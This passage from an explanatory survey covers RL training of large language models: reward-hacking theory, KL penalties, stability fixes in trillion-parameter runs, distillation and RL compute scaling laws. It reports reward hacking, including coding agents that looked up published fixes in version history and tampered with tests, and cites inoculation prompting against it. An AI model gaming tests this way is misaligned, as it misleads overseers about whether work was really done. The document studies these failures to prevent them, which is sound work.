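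No real reward meets that standard, so every reward in use is hackable. Training won't necessarily lead to hacking, though, because the theorem covers all possible policies, including ones that training would never reach. In the example, an optimizer that keeps improving the proxy ends up at the good answer, which has the highest score. Skalse and colleagues also showed that the strict result requires an unlimited range of policies, and that useful unhackable proxies exist when the number of policies is finite.

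Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how often huge errors occur. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if very large values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve or any exponential decline. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, and the true reward may not improve at all.

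Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². An error above one million then has a chance of one in a trillion under the reference model. Now let the policy give such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behave exactly as before. The proxy's average rises by at least 1,000. The KL divergence is about

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02

The gain of 1,000 far outweighs the penalty on such a small divergence, even though 99.9% of the answers are unchanged. If the errors followed a bell curve, a divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

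Light-tailed errors do less harm. Gao and colleagues analyzed the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point of true reward, and more optimization always helps. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors.

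So the heavy-tailed error that makes a KL penalty fail doesn't seem to occur in ordinary reward models, and it can't occur in a pass-or-fail check, whose error is never more than 1. It's more plausible for open-ended rewards such as a program's measured speed, where one timing bug could make the program appear a million times faster, but capping the reward removes the heavy tail.

But the reassuring result also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which is often false. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the true reward fell, which can't happen if errors are independent and normally distributed. They think the main cause was that the proxy reward models failed on answers unlike their training data. These errors depend on which answers the policy learns to produce, and they can occur even when the error distribution has a light tail.

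### Which remedies work?

KL penalties mostly slow the policy's movement away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't improve it at a given distance from the starting policy, though they thought this might depend on the settings.

A penalty also can't tell a hack from an honest solution. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

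π_ref(answer) · e^(reward / β)

All passing answers have the same reward, so they all grow by the same factor. Suppose that on a hard task, ten out of every 10,000 answers from the reference model are hacks and one is an honest solution. With β = 0.04, the factor is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so practically all answers pass, and 91% of them are hacks. With β = 0.2, the factor is only 148, so hacks make up about 13% of answers and honest solutions 1.3%. The stronger penalty makes both less common but doesn't change their ratio.

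The same arithmetic supports **repairing the environment**. If better tests catch nine of the ten hacks, the share of hacks among passing answers falls from 91% to 50%. If the model instead practices on easier tasks first, until it solves this one honestly 1% of the time, the share falls to 9% with the same faulty tests. Repairs have to be thorough, because any remaining hack gets the full reward. But they address the cause, and preventing the hacks was one of three measures that worked in Anthropic's study. The other two were more varied safety training and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable on this task. The model still hacks, but it no longer learns that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Inoculation prompting cut the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, even though the model hacked more than 99% of the time.

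Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect this. With an inoculation prompt, a model that aims to follow instructions can score about as well as one that only seeks reward, so training is less likely to favor the reward-seeking model. But inoculation prompting doesn't improve the work itself, so a developer who wants a function that actually sorts still has to fix the tests.

**Early stopping** sacrifices little of the gain if well timed. In the worked example of Gao's curve, stopping at a distance of 10 instead of 20 uses a quarter of the KL divergence and keeps 84% of the possible gain. But the peak is hard to find. A held-out test can reveal it, but the test has to cover more than the training task, as the damage to AIME scores in the length study shows.

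**Refreshed reward models** can move the peak. The developer pauses, collects new human judgments on the policy's current answers and trains a new reward model. If k reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With four reward models, the example's reward at a distance of 20 rises from 5 to about 12, and the peak moves to a distance of 80 with a reward of 20. This is optimistic because it assumes each new model starts with the same α and β, as if the easy improvements never ran out. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once k is large enough. Refreshing the reward model also doesn't reduce ordinary noise in the judgments, which is part of α, and it can't correct a mistake that the human judges keep making.

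Aouad and colleagues cite work that lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain, or combines several reward models so that an answer has to score well on more than one. Both methods reduce over-optimization. They help most when the models give a bad answer different scores, and don't help at all when every model has learned the same error.

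## How do laboratories keep very large runs going?

A run on a trillion-parameter model can suffer from noise, policy lag, rounding errors, lost entropy and reward hacking at once, and each failure wastes far more computing time than it would on a small model. In June 2026, Microsoft AI described in unusual detail how it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. The largest RL job used 4,864 GPUs, 4,096 for the sampler and 768 for the trainer. At that size, a collapse that nobody notices for a day wastes nearly 117,000 GPU-hours.

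Training began from a model that had not been trained on worked reasoning, so RL had to develop the skill from scratch. Microsoft trained three specialist models and later combined them. One covered science, mathematics and competitive programming, another covered coding agents and tool use, and the third covered helpfulness and safety. The first took the longest to train. Microsoft says only that it needed "a large number of RL steps", though one plot shows 800 steps of a run.

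### What diverged in Microsoft's runs

Early on, small numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer sometimes built up until a run diverged. Microsoft reduced these differences by using the same 16-bit format in both and by adding routing replay.

A second mismatch came from *top-p sampling*, which samples only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p, here 97%. This keeps junk tokens out of the rollouts. But when the trainer still computed gradients for the excluded tokens, runs could diverge within a few steps. The trainer now excludes the same tokens as the sampler.

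As rollouts got longer, the model also began to mix foreign words into its English reasoning. These mixed-language rollouts coincided with jumps in the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities, and training eventually became unstable. Microsoft added a small reward for staying in English that shrinks with each foreign word. Top-p sampling worked about as well against foreign words, which suggests that very unlikely tokens caused the problem, not the languages themselves.

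The gradient norm sometimes spiked because PPO and GRPO don't clip a token that has become more likely if it comes from a wrong rollout, however large its importance ratio. Suppose such a token's probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.02. Its ratio is 200, so it counts 200 times as much as a token whose probability hasn't changed. Microsoft's *outer clip* made spikes rarer by dropping any token with a ratio above 50, though this also lost a few useful corrections.

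### A clipping range that follows entropy

Microsoft also found that the upper clipping limit needed careful tuning. Entropy exploded when the limit was too high and collapsed when it was too low. So the limit moves during training, while the lower one stays fixed:

lower limit = 1 − ε

upper limit = 1 / (1 − ε) + k

With ε = 0.6, the lower limit is 0.4 and the upper limit starts at 2.5, so a token's probability can initially fall or rise by up to a factor of 2.5. Earlier experiments showed that letting rare tokens in correct rollouts rise further increases entropy. After each step, the trainer therefore raises the upper limit by increasing k by 0.25 if entropy is below a target of 0.3, and lowers it by reducing k by 0.25 if entropy is above the target. Since k stays between 0 and 2.5, the most a token with a probability of 0.01 in a correct rollout can rise to is between 0.025 and 0.05.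 Microsoft found that adjusting the limit this way worked better than an entropy bonus.

Microsoft also filters problems by difficulty. Its sampler first tries each problem 16 times, and continues to a full group of 128 rollouts only if between one and twelve of those attempts succeed. The trainer then keeps the group only if 10% to 80% of its rollouts pass. This filter may explain why Microsoft could use a length penalty safely, although similar penalties ruined the small models that Lee and colleagues trained. In those models' training, GRPO turned tiny length differences between wrong answers into full-sized updates, whereas Microsoft's filter removes groups in which every answer is wrong.

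Microsoft's sampler gets new weights every five updates, and its trainer discards rollouts that are more than 40 updates old. Long rollouts lag the most and usually come from the hardest problems, so Microsoft cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁷ as the length limit grew. Multiplying the five-update interval by the initial learning rate gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the level at which models collapsed in Song and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used plain GRPO and much smaller models, so their boundary isn't a general limit.

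### Restarting from a run's own answers

Microsoft found that returning to an earlier checkpoint after a collapse often fails because the weights are already damaged many steps before the score drops. Similarly, in one of Xu and colleagues' lagged runs, successive gradients lined up 70 steps before the collapse.

Microsoft's solution was *self-distillation*. It collected rollouts from the RL run and trained a copy of the pre-RL model to imitate them. The new model keeps most of the skill without the damaged weights, and RL continues from there. The same method carried progress over to newer base models and let Microsoft filter out rollouts that showed reward hacking.

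About a million rollouts were enough. Using many more brought little benefit and risked narrowing the policy so much that it had little left to explore. Rollouts from several late checkpoints worked better than rollouts from the final one alone, probably because they were more varied. Microsoft also used a high rate of *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to raise entropy before RL resumed. Training on only correct rollouts worked no better than training on a mixture of correct and wrong ones.

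Collapses that required this treatment became less frequent as Microsoft improved its software and algorithms. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 73.5% on SWE-Bench Verified.

### A trillion parameters without worked solutions

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained another trillion-parameter model at Ant Group and Renmin University, using only 320 GPUs. They gave it problems with reference answers but no examples of reasoning to imitate. Such a model rarely reasons step by step at first, so training has to make rare tokens much more likely. They therefore kept every token's gradient and capped the weight on each gradient at 5, as in CISPO.

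This speeds up learning but makes training less stable. In tests on a 104-billion-parameter model, CISPO learned fastest and was the least stable, followed on both measures by DAPO and then GRPO. GSPO kept entropy high, but its answers hardly grew longer.

Tang and colleagues stabilized training mainly by changing the importance ratio so that it divides the trainer's probability by the sampler's. A ratio that takes both probabilities from the sampler can't reflect any mismatch with the trainer. On the 104-billion-parameter model, training collapsed within about 800 steps with the standard ratio and at about step 2,700 with IcePop, a method that adds a threshold on the ratios. The run with the corrected ratio remained stable.

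Training in these tests also needed a KL penalty. Without it, the gap between sampler and trainer kept growing, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. The penalty's weight was only 0.0001, and its reference was reset to the latest policy every 400 steps.

Tang and colleagues also used 32-bit numbers in the two places where the network computes exponentials, because exponentials magnify rounding errors. Neighboring bfloat16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.0625 and its exponential by about 6%. The rest of the network stayed in 16 bits.

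Even when a run didn't collapse, simply scaling it up gave poor results. The reasoning was repetitive and hard to read, and kept getting longer even on problems the model already solved. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely raised the reward. With a loose rule about answer format, the model learned to append endless garbled text after its answer. Giving no credit unless the answer ended properly fixed this.

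They attributed the growth in answer length to a loss that counts every token equally, and found that dividing each answer's loss by its length kept length flat. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that the same division made answers longer. But the division favors longer answers only when they are wrong, so its overall effect may depend on how often long answers are correct.

The long answers also widened the numerical gap between sampler and trainer. So after the first stage of RL, Tang and colleagues used self-distillation too. They fine-tuned the original base model on the shortest correct answers, with redundant parts removed. Microsoft had found that choosing the shortest answers worked worse than choosing at random, but Tang and colleagues wanted shorter reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, and a second stage of RL, with division by length and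 no KL penalty, raised it to 92.5%.

Tang and colleagues also describe two phases of learning. In the *discovery* phase, pass@1024 rises as the model finds solutions it almost never produced before. In the *sharpening* phase, pass@1024 levels off while the accuracy of single answers keeps improving. A run's main score can therefore keep rising long after the model has stopped becoming able to solve new problems.

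### Three recipes compared

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists four additions to GRPO, one of which corrects the KL penalty. The usual estimate of the penalty for each sampled token is r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. When the policy gives a token less probability than the reference does, the gradient of this estimate pushes the policy's probability up with a weight of r − 1. If the reference gives the token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.0001, r is 1,000 and the weight is 999. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the importance ratio before taking the gradient, which makes the gradient correct on average. When that ratio is close to 1, the weight becomes log r, or about 6.9 in this example.

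The second addition drops a wrong rollout if its tokens have become much less likely, on average, since the sampler generated them. Correct rollouts stay in the batch however old they are. This fits the finding by Le Roux and colleagues that old wrong answers cause most of the damage. The other two additions are routing replay and excluding the same tokens in the trainer and sampler, which Microsoft took from DeepSeek. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), a small model collapsed at step 100 without routing replay and remained stable for 250 steps with it.

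| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ring-Zero | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Corrected; weak or absent for mathematics | Very small, in the first stage only | None in the main objective |
| Large importance ratios | Clipping; drops old wrong rollouts | Caps weights at 5 | Moving upper limit; outer clip at 50 |
| Numerical mismatch | Routing replay; same excluded tokens | Corrected ratio; 32-bit exponentials | Same 16-bit format; routing replay; same excluded tokens |
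| Self-distillation | Not part of the recipe | Once, after the first stage | After collapses and for new base models |

All three address the mismatch between sampler and trainer, but they differ in whether they use a KL penalty. Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter run crashed without one, while Microsoft trained a model nearly ten times as large without it. Microsoft may not have needed the penalty because its moving limit serves part of the same purpose by controlling entropy.

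A serious weakness of this comparison is that laboratories mostly publish runs that worked. The three reports describe collapses but don't say how many runs failed or how much computing time the failures wasted. Tang and colleagues ran their comparisons on the 104-billion-parameter model because they lacked the resources to run them on the larger one, and DeepSeek gives no figures for what each addition contributed. The reports show that long runs at this scale are possible, but they don't give enough information to estimate how likely a new run is to succeed.

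### How engineers catch and diagnose failures

Engineers watch the reward, entropy, gradient norm and answer length, along with the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities. Microsoft also uses a language model to flag possible reward hacking in its coding runs, and people review the flagged rollouts. Reviewers have found agents searching the internet and the project's version history for the published fix, and tampering with the tests.

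With thousands of GPUs, some hardware fails regularly. Each of Microsoft's sampler servers tests itself by generating text and restarts if something is wrong. One program restarts the whole job if too few parts are still running, and another checks for the harder case where every part seems to work but training has stopped advancing.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) warns that restarting rollouts from the beginning after a routine interruption can bias training toward short answers. Suppose the policy writes 1,000-token and 10,000-token answers equally often, and each 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk of interruption. About 99% of the short answers finish without interruption but only 90% of the long ones do, so after restarts short answers make up about 52% of the batch instead of the original 50%. DeepSeek saves every token as it is generated, so the sampler can continue where it stopped.

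None of these reports gives a fixed rule for when to roll back an RL run. During DeepSeek-V4's pretraining, however, a spike in the loss automatically triggered a short rollback. Rollbacks alone didn't stop the spikes from recurring, so the system also temporarily chose experts using slightly older weights. A rollback helps only if something changes afterwards, and knowing what to change requires some idea of the cause.

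Finding the cause on the full model is expensive, because a fault may appear only after long training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, group the faults they met on Huawei's AI chips as follows:

| Kind of fault | What engineers see | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model state | Sampler and trainer diverge; a run can't resume from a checkpoint | Errors in copying or converting weights; mismatched parallel settings |
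| Numerical | Probabilities or gradients differ | Different kernels, precision or order of addition |
| Expert routing | Unusual or unbalanced choice of experts | Router errors; tokens sent to the wrong experts |
| Optimization | Reward falls; KL divergence rises | Poor settings; problems with the reward or KL penalty; weak gradient clipping |

The symptoms overlap, so engineers need to test possible causes one at a time. Wang and colleagues do this on a *proxy model*, a smaller version of a mixture-of-experts model that keeps most of its structure. They first run sample text through the full model and measure how similar its experts are, based on the router's weights for them, how often the router picks them together, and the kind of input they receive. They then cluster the experts and keep the most frequently used one from each cluster. They don't average or retrain the experts, since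 this could change the routing behavior they want to study.

The proxies needed 50% to 87.5% fewer chips and cut the cost of a training step by up to 33.3 times. Wang and colleagues count a fault as reproduced if the proxy shows the same kind of anomaly, moving in the same direction with a similar trend over time. This is a loose standard, because many different faults make the KL divergence rise. A proxy should work well for a faulty kernel, because it runs the kernel just as the full model does. It is less reliable for problems that depend on size, such as the mismatch that SGLang's developers saw worsen in larger models.

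### Training specialists and merging them

Laboratories can also limit the damage from a collapse by training separate specialist models instead of training everything in one run. If a coding specialist collapses, the mathematics specialist is unaffected, and engineers can adjust the settings for each. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used specialists to write training examples for a single model, which then went through thousands of steps of RL on all kinds of tasks. For DeepSeek-V4, it replaced that final RL stage entirely with *on-policy distillation*, merging more than ten specialists into one model.

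In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. A specialist, called the teacher, then gives its own probability for each next token at every point in that answer. The trainer minimizes

KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher)

Because the student wrote the answer, it learns what the teacher would do in situations the student actually reaches, including after its own mistakes.

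Distillation should be more stable than RL because the student gets information at every token instead of one reward at the end, so there is much less noise about which token mattered. The teacher also stays fixed, which avoids the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe in policies that learn from a changing copy of themselves.

On-policy distillation can still become unstable, depending on how the trainer estimates the divergence between student and teacher. One method that takes little compute looks only at the token the student sampled and uses log(π_teacher / π_student) as the advantage. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the teacher gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The advantage is −0.10 when the student draws the first token and +2.30 when it draws the second, so the more informative signal arrives only once in a hundred draws. DeepSeek reports that this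 method has high variance and often causes instability, so it compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that losing the information about alternative tokens may do more harm when there are many teachers.

Storing those probabilities for a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which merges four specialists, uses fewer resources by keeping only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and grouping the rest together. It also weights the differences by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.

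The approach has spread quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety, using the same full-vocabulary comparison as DeepSeek. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026), was distilled from nine teachers, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, with one teacher for each of three levels of reasoning effort in general, agent and coding tasks. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra also combines RL with several teachers.

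Microsoft merged its three specialists more simply, by training one model to imitate their written answers. It then ran a short final stage of RL for safety and style. During that stage, the model's reasoning slowly got worse unless Microsoft kept including some mathematics and coding problems and allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens.

Specialist training therefore moves much of the instability without removing it, because each specialist still has to go through RL. Microsoft's repeated collapses happened while it was training a specialist. Distillation can also fail, as *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses. The main benefit is that laboratories have to train each skill with RL only once. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their 104-billion-parameter base model on answers from a model that had already been through RL, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, compared with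 71.2% after its own long RL run.

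## Does more reinforcement learning compute keep improving the model?

A laboratory that can keep a run stable for weeks still has to decide when to stop. Over the past two years, laboratories have let RL run much longer. Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three models used for pretraining and for RL:

| Model | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
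| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The figures for Inkling 2 Small are uncertain because its developer reported how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. Lambert assumes about 1,500. If the actual number was 3,000, RL used only about twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

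As recently as June 2025, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis wrote that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. According to the firm's later figures, reproduced by Lambert, post-training, which includes RL, grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

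This spending shows that laboratories expect more RL to help, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement. Reflection AI reported that its model Beam kept improving as it added RL compute, according to *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the announcement. But Beam still scored below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, in seven of nine comparisons. Some of the benefit may not show up in accuracy. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection also trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens.

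### An S-shaped law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study of how RL performance grows with compute. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. From a set of about 53,000 problems they held out 1,000, and every 100 updates they measured the policy's average pass rate on those. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

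R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a run starts at a pass rate of 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, a B of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40. It rises to 0.50 after 30,000 GPU-hours, 0.56 after 90,000 and 0.59 after 270,000. With a B of 2, the run would reach 0.56 after only 30,000 GPU-hours, but it would still level off at 0.6.

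An S-shape makes sense because the learning signal is weakest when nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all pass. But the data mostly support the upper bend, and the evidence for the lower half is thin. In these runs the pass rate rose sharply during roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, and Khatri and colleagues excluded that period from their fits.

### What raises the ceiling?

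Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the policy reach it sooner. The biggest single improvement came from computing the network's final layer in 32-bit numbers, which reduced the mismatch between sampler and trainer and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's clipped objective with CISPO or GSPO also raised it by a large margin. Leaving out prompts whose rollouts all had the same result raised it by less, as did dropping problems once the policy solved them at least 90% of the time.

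Changing how GRPO scales its advantages had almost no effect on the ceiling. PipelineRL, an asynchronous setup that sends new weights to the sampler as soon as they are ready, mainly saved time. Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it also raised the ceiling. In their abstract, they describe such choices as a matter of speed, but in an appendix they list PipelineRL among the few that change the ceiling.

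They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied its scale:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 rollouts per batch, 16 per prompt | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 512 rollouts per batch | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per batch | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| 768 rollouts per batch, 32 per prompt | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
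| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Across three repeats of the standard run, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so differences below about 0.02 could be noise. The gains from larger batches, longer answers and the larger model are all bigger than that.

The runs with higher ceilings were slower at first. The policy made half its gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours with the standard batch and about 10,900 with the largest. A laboratory that compared the two after 5,000 GPU-hours would pick the standard batch, which is the worse choice for a long run.

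Model size had the largest effect. Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. It was also more stable. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down once 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the length limit, and on Scout that share stayed below 2%. But runs with GSPO sometimes diverged on both models, and only the smaller one recovered when the researchers restarted it from an earlier checkpoint.

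### A low ceiling can be a stability problem

After assembling ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues reversed one design choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. No single change moved the performance ceiling by more than the noise. Even the 32-bit final layer, which had added nine points to the earlier method, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Scout.

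The likely reason is that several parts of the recipe protect against the same errors, so the others still provide protection when one is removed. If so, numerical errors were partly responsible for the ceiling of 0.52, and the model could have done better. A plateau in a healthy-looking run therefore doesn't prove that RL can't improve the model further, because the plateau may come from a fault too small to cause a collapse.

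The fitted ceiling depends on the model, the problems, the length of the answers and the training method, and the curve alone can't show how much each one limits performance.

### How far ahead can the curve predict?

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and performance in the second half followed the curve closely. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. The curves also held in a joint run on mathematics and coding.

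These tests were easier than they may seem because the curves had already started to flatten. According to the fitted constants, the largest run had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when the prediction began. A laboratory would most like to predict the ceiling from the steep part of the curve, which is much harder.

Still, the right answer wasn't automatic. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the largest run with a power law, the type of curve that researchers normally use for pretraining:

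R(C) = A − D / C^B

Here D is another constant. Fitted to the same first half of the run, the power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but leaving out slightly more of the early data lowered this to 0.74. The two formulas are nearly the same at high compute, where the S-curve's distance from its ceiling also shrinks in proportion to 1/C^B. They differ in the middle of the run, where most of the data lie.

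If the S-curve is right, doubling the largest run again, to 200,000 GPU-hours, would add less than 2% of the total gain, assuming the same model and problems. A standard run of 16,000 GPU-hours went through its training problems about ten times, so its plateau may partly reflect a shortage of new problems.

### The log-linear law

Other researchers have fitted a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b:

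R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists three groups that have used this law, including Meta, which used it for its Muse Spark model.

An S-curve looks almost straight near its midpoint when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, the line tangent to the S-curve at 10,000 GPU-hours rises by 0.11 each time compute triples. It predicts 0.51, 0.62 and 0.73 after one, two and three triplings, while the S-curve gives 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, so the gap grows from about one point to 14.

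The log-linear law must eventually fail if the score is a percentage. In the example, the line passes 100% at about 4 million GPU-hours. The real curve must flatten before then, because each further point has to come from a shrinking set of failures. A five-point gain means fixing a tenth of the failures when half of all answers are wrong, but all of them when only 5% are wrong.

Cheng and colleagues tested both laws by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the laws to the first 200 steps and continued both runs to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

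Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable, and on average each explained more than 99% of the variation. After that, the run on mathematics alone followed the log-linear law more closely. The run with added coding problems began to level off, and the S-curve better predicted its scores on two mathematics benchmarks and a planning benchmark, as well as its average score. So a small change in the training data changed which law predicted better.

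Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to the end of the runs, at about twice the compute used to fit them. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable, and the average over many benchmarks was steadier than any single benchmark. This was a harder test than the ScaleRL study's, which mostly used held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why both laws fit so well. In their simplified model of reasoning, a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes successful strategies more likely. They prove that either law can closely approximate the reward over a limited range, with an error bound below 1% for ranges of up to 30%. A good fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence for either law and doesn't establish whether the run has a ceiling. The shape of the curve as it levels off is also uncertain,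 since *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a different saturating curve, an exponential approach to a plateau, from a simplified model of GRPO's dynamics.

### How should a laboratory divide its compute?

The ScaleRL study compared recipes for a given pretrained model, so it doesn't show whether extra compute would help more in pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the two stages together, using chess to keep the cost down. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained four sizes of model with GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

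They fitted the following joint law to 36 combinations of pretraining and RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at the reference amount of RL compute, and g gives the gain in score from each tenfold increase in that compute.

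Pretraining improves both f, the score at the reference RL compute, and g, the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and at the highest RL compute the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. For example, suppose longer pretraining raises f from 0.30 to 0.45 and g from 0.05 to 0.08. It then adds 12 points to the score at a tenth of the reference RL compute (0.25 to 0.37) and 15 points at the full amount.

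Shen and colleagues advise putting a small budget mostly into pretraining and giving RL a larger share as the budget grows. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% of total compute. When they used the joint law to choose the model size as well, the best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

These shares can't be compared directly with the larger ones for Beam and Inkling 2 Small. Shen and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, while Lambert's table counts GPU-hours, which make RL's share look larger. Shen and colleagues also warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models. Their chess models had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and may behave differently from much larger models. However, the same general pattern appeared when they repeated the experiment on mathematics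 with a 1-billion-parameter language model.

The best way to divide compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the goal. RL steadily improved the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. In the larger models, it did little for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and more pretraining often helped more. A laboratory that can sample many answers and check them may therefore want to put a larger share of its compute into pretraining than one that needs the first answer to be right.

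Shen and colleagues made the joint law log-linear, with no plateau, because most of their runs were too short to locate one. Only the runs with the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to fit an S-curve, and in those a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher plateau. Together with Scout's result, this suggests that starting RL from a better model can raise the plateau.

### What does a ceiling say about harder problems?

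A model's percentage score can level off while its ability keeps growing. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) measured RL agents with an Elo rating, which has no upper limit, and found that the rating rose log-linearly with compute. The trend reliably predicted ratings at up to a hundred times more compute.

The Elo system, which chess players use, turns a difference in rating into a chance of winning. With a lead of 400 points, a player's expected odds are 10 to 1. Suppose a model gains 400 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and begins level with one opponent and 400 points behind another. Its expected scores as compute triples are:

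| Compute | Against the first opponent | Against the stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 75% | 23% |
| 9 | 90% | 47% |
| 27 | 96% | 73% |

The last tripling adds only 6 points against the first opponent but 26 against the stronger one. Someone who looked only at the first column would think the model had nearly stopped improving. That column follows the S-shaped law exactly, with a start of 0, a ceiling of 1 and a B of 1.

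ScaleRL's plateaus are different because they lie between 0.59 and 0.71, well below 1. The policy still failed on many attempts, and more training of the same kind barely helped. These plateaus are averages, so they don't show how the failures were spread across problems. A pass rate of 0.6 could mean that the policy always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, or that it solves every problem 60% of the time. In the first case, the policy has no successes to learn from on the remaining problems. In the second, it has plenty, so something else must be limiting it, such as noise or a flaw in the training method.

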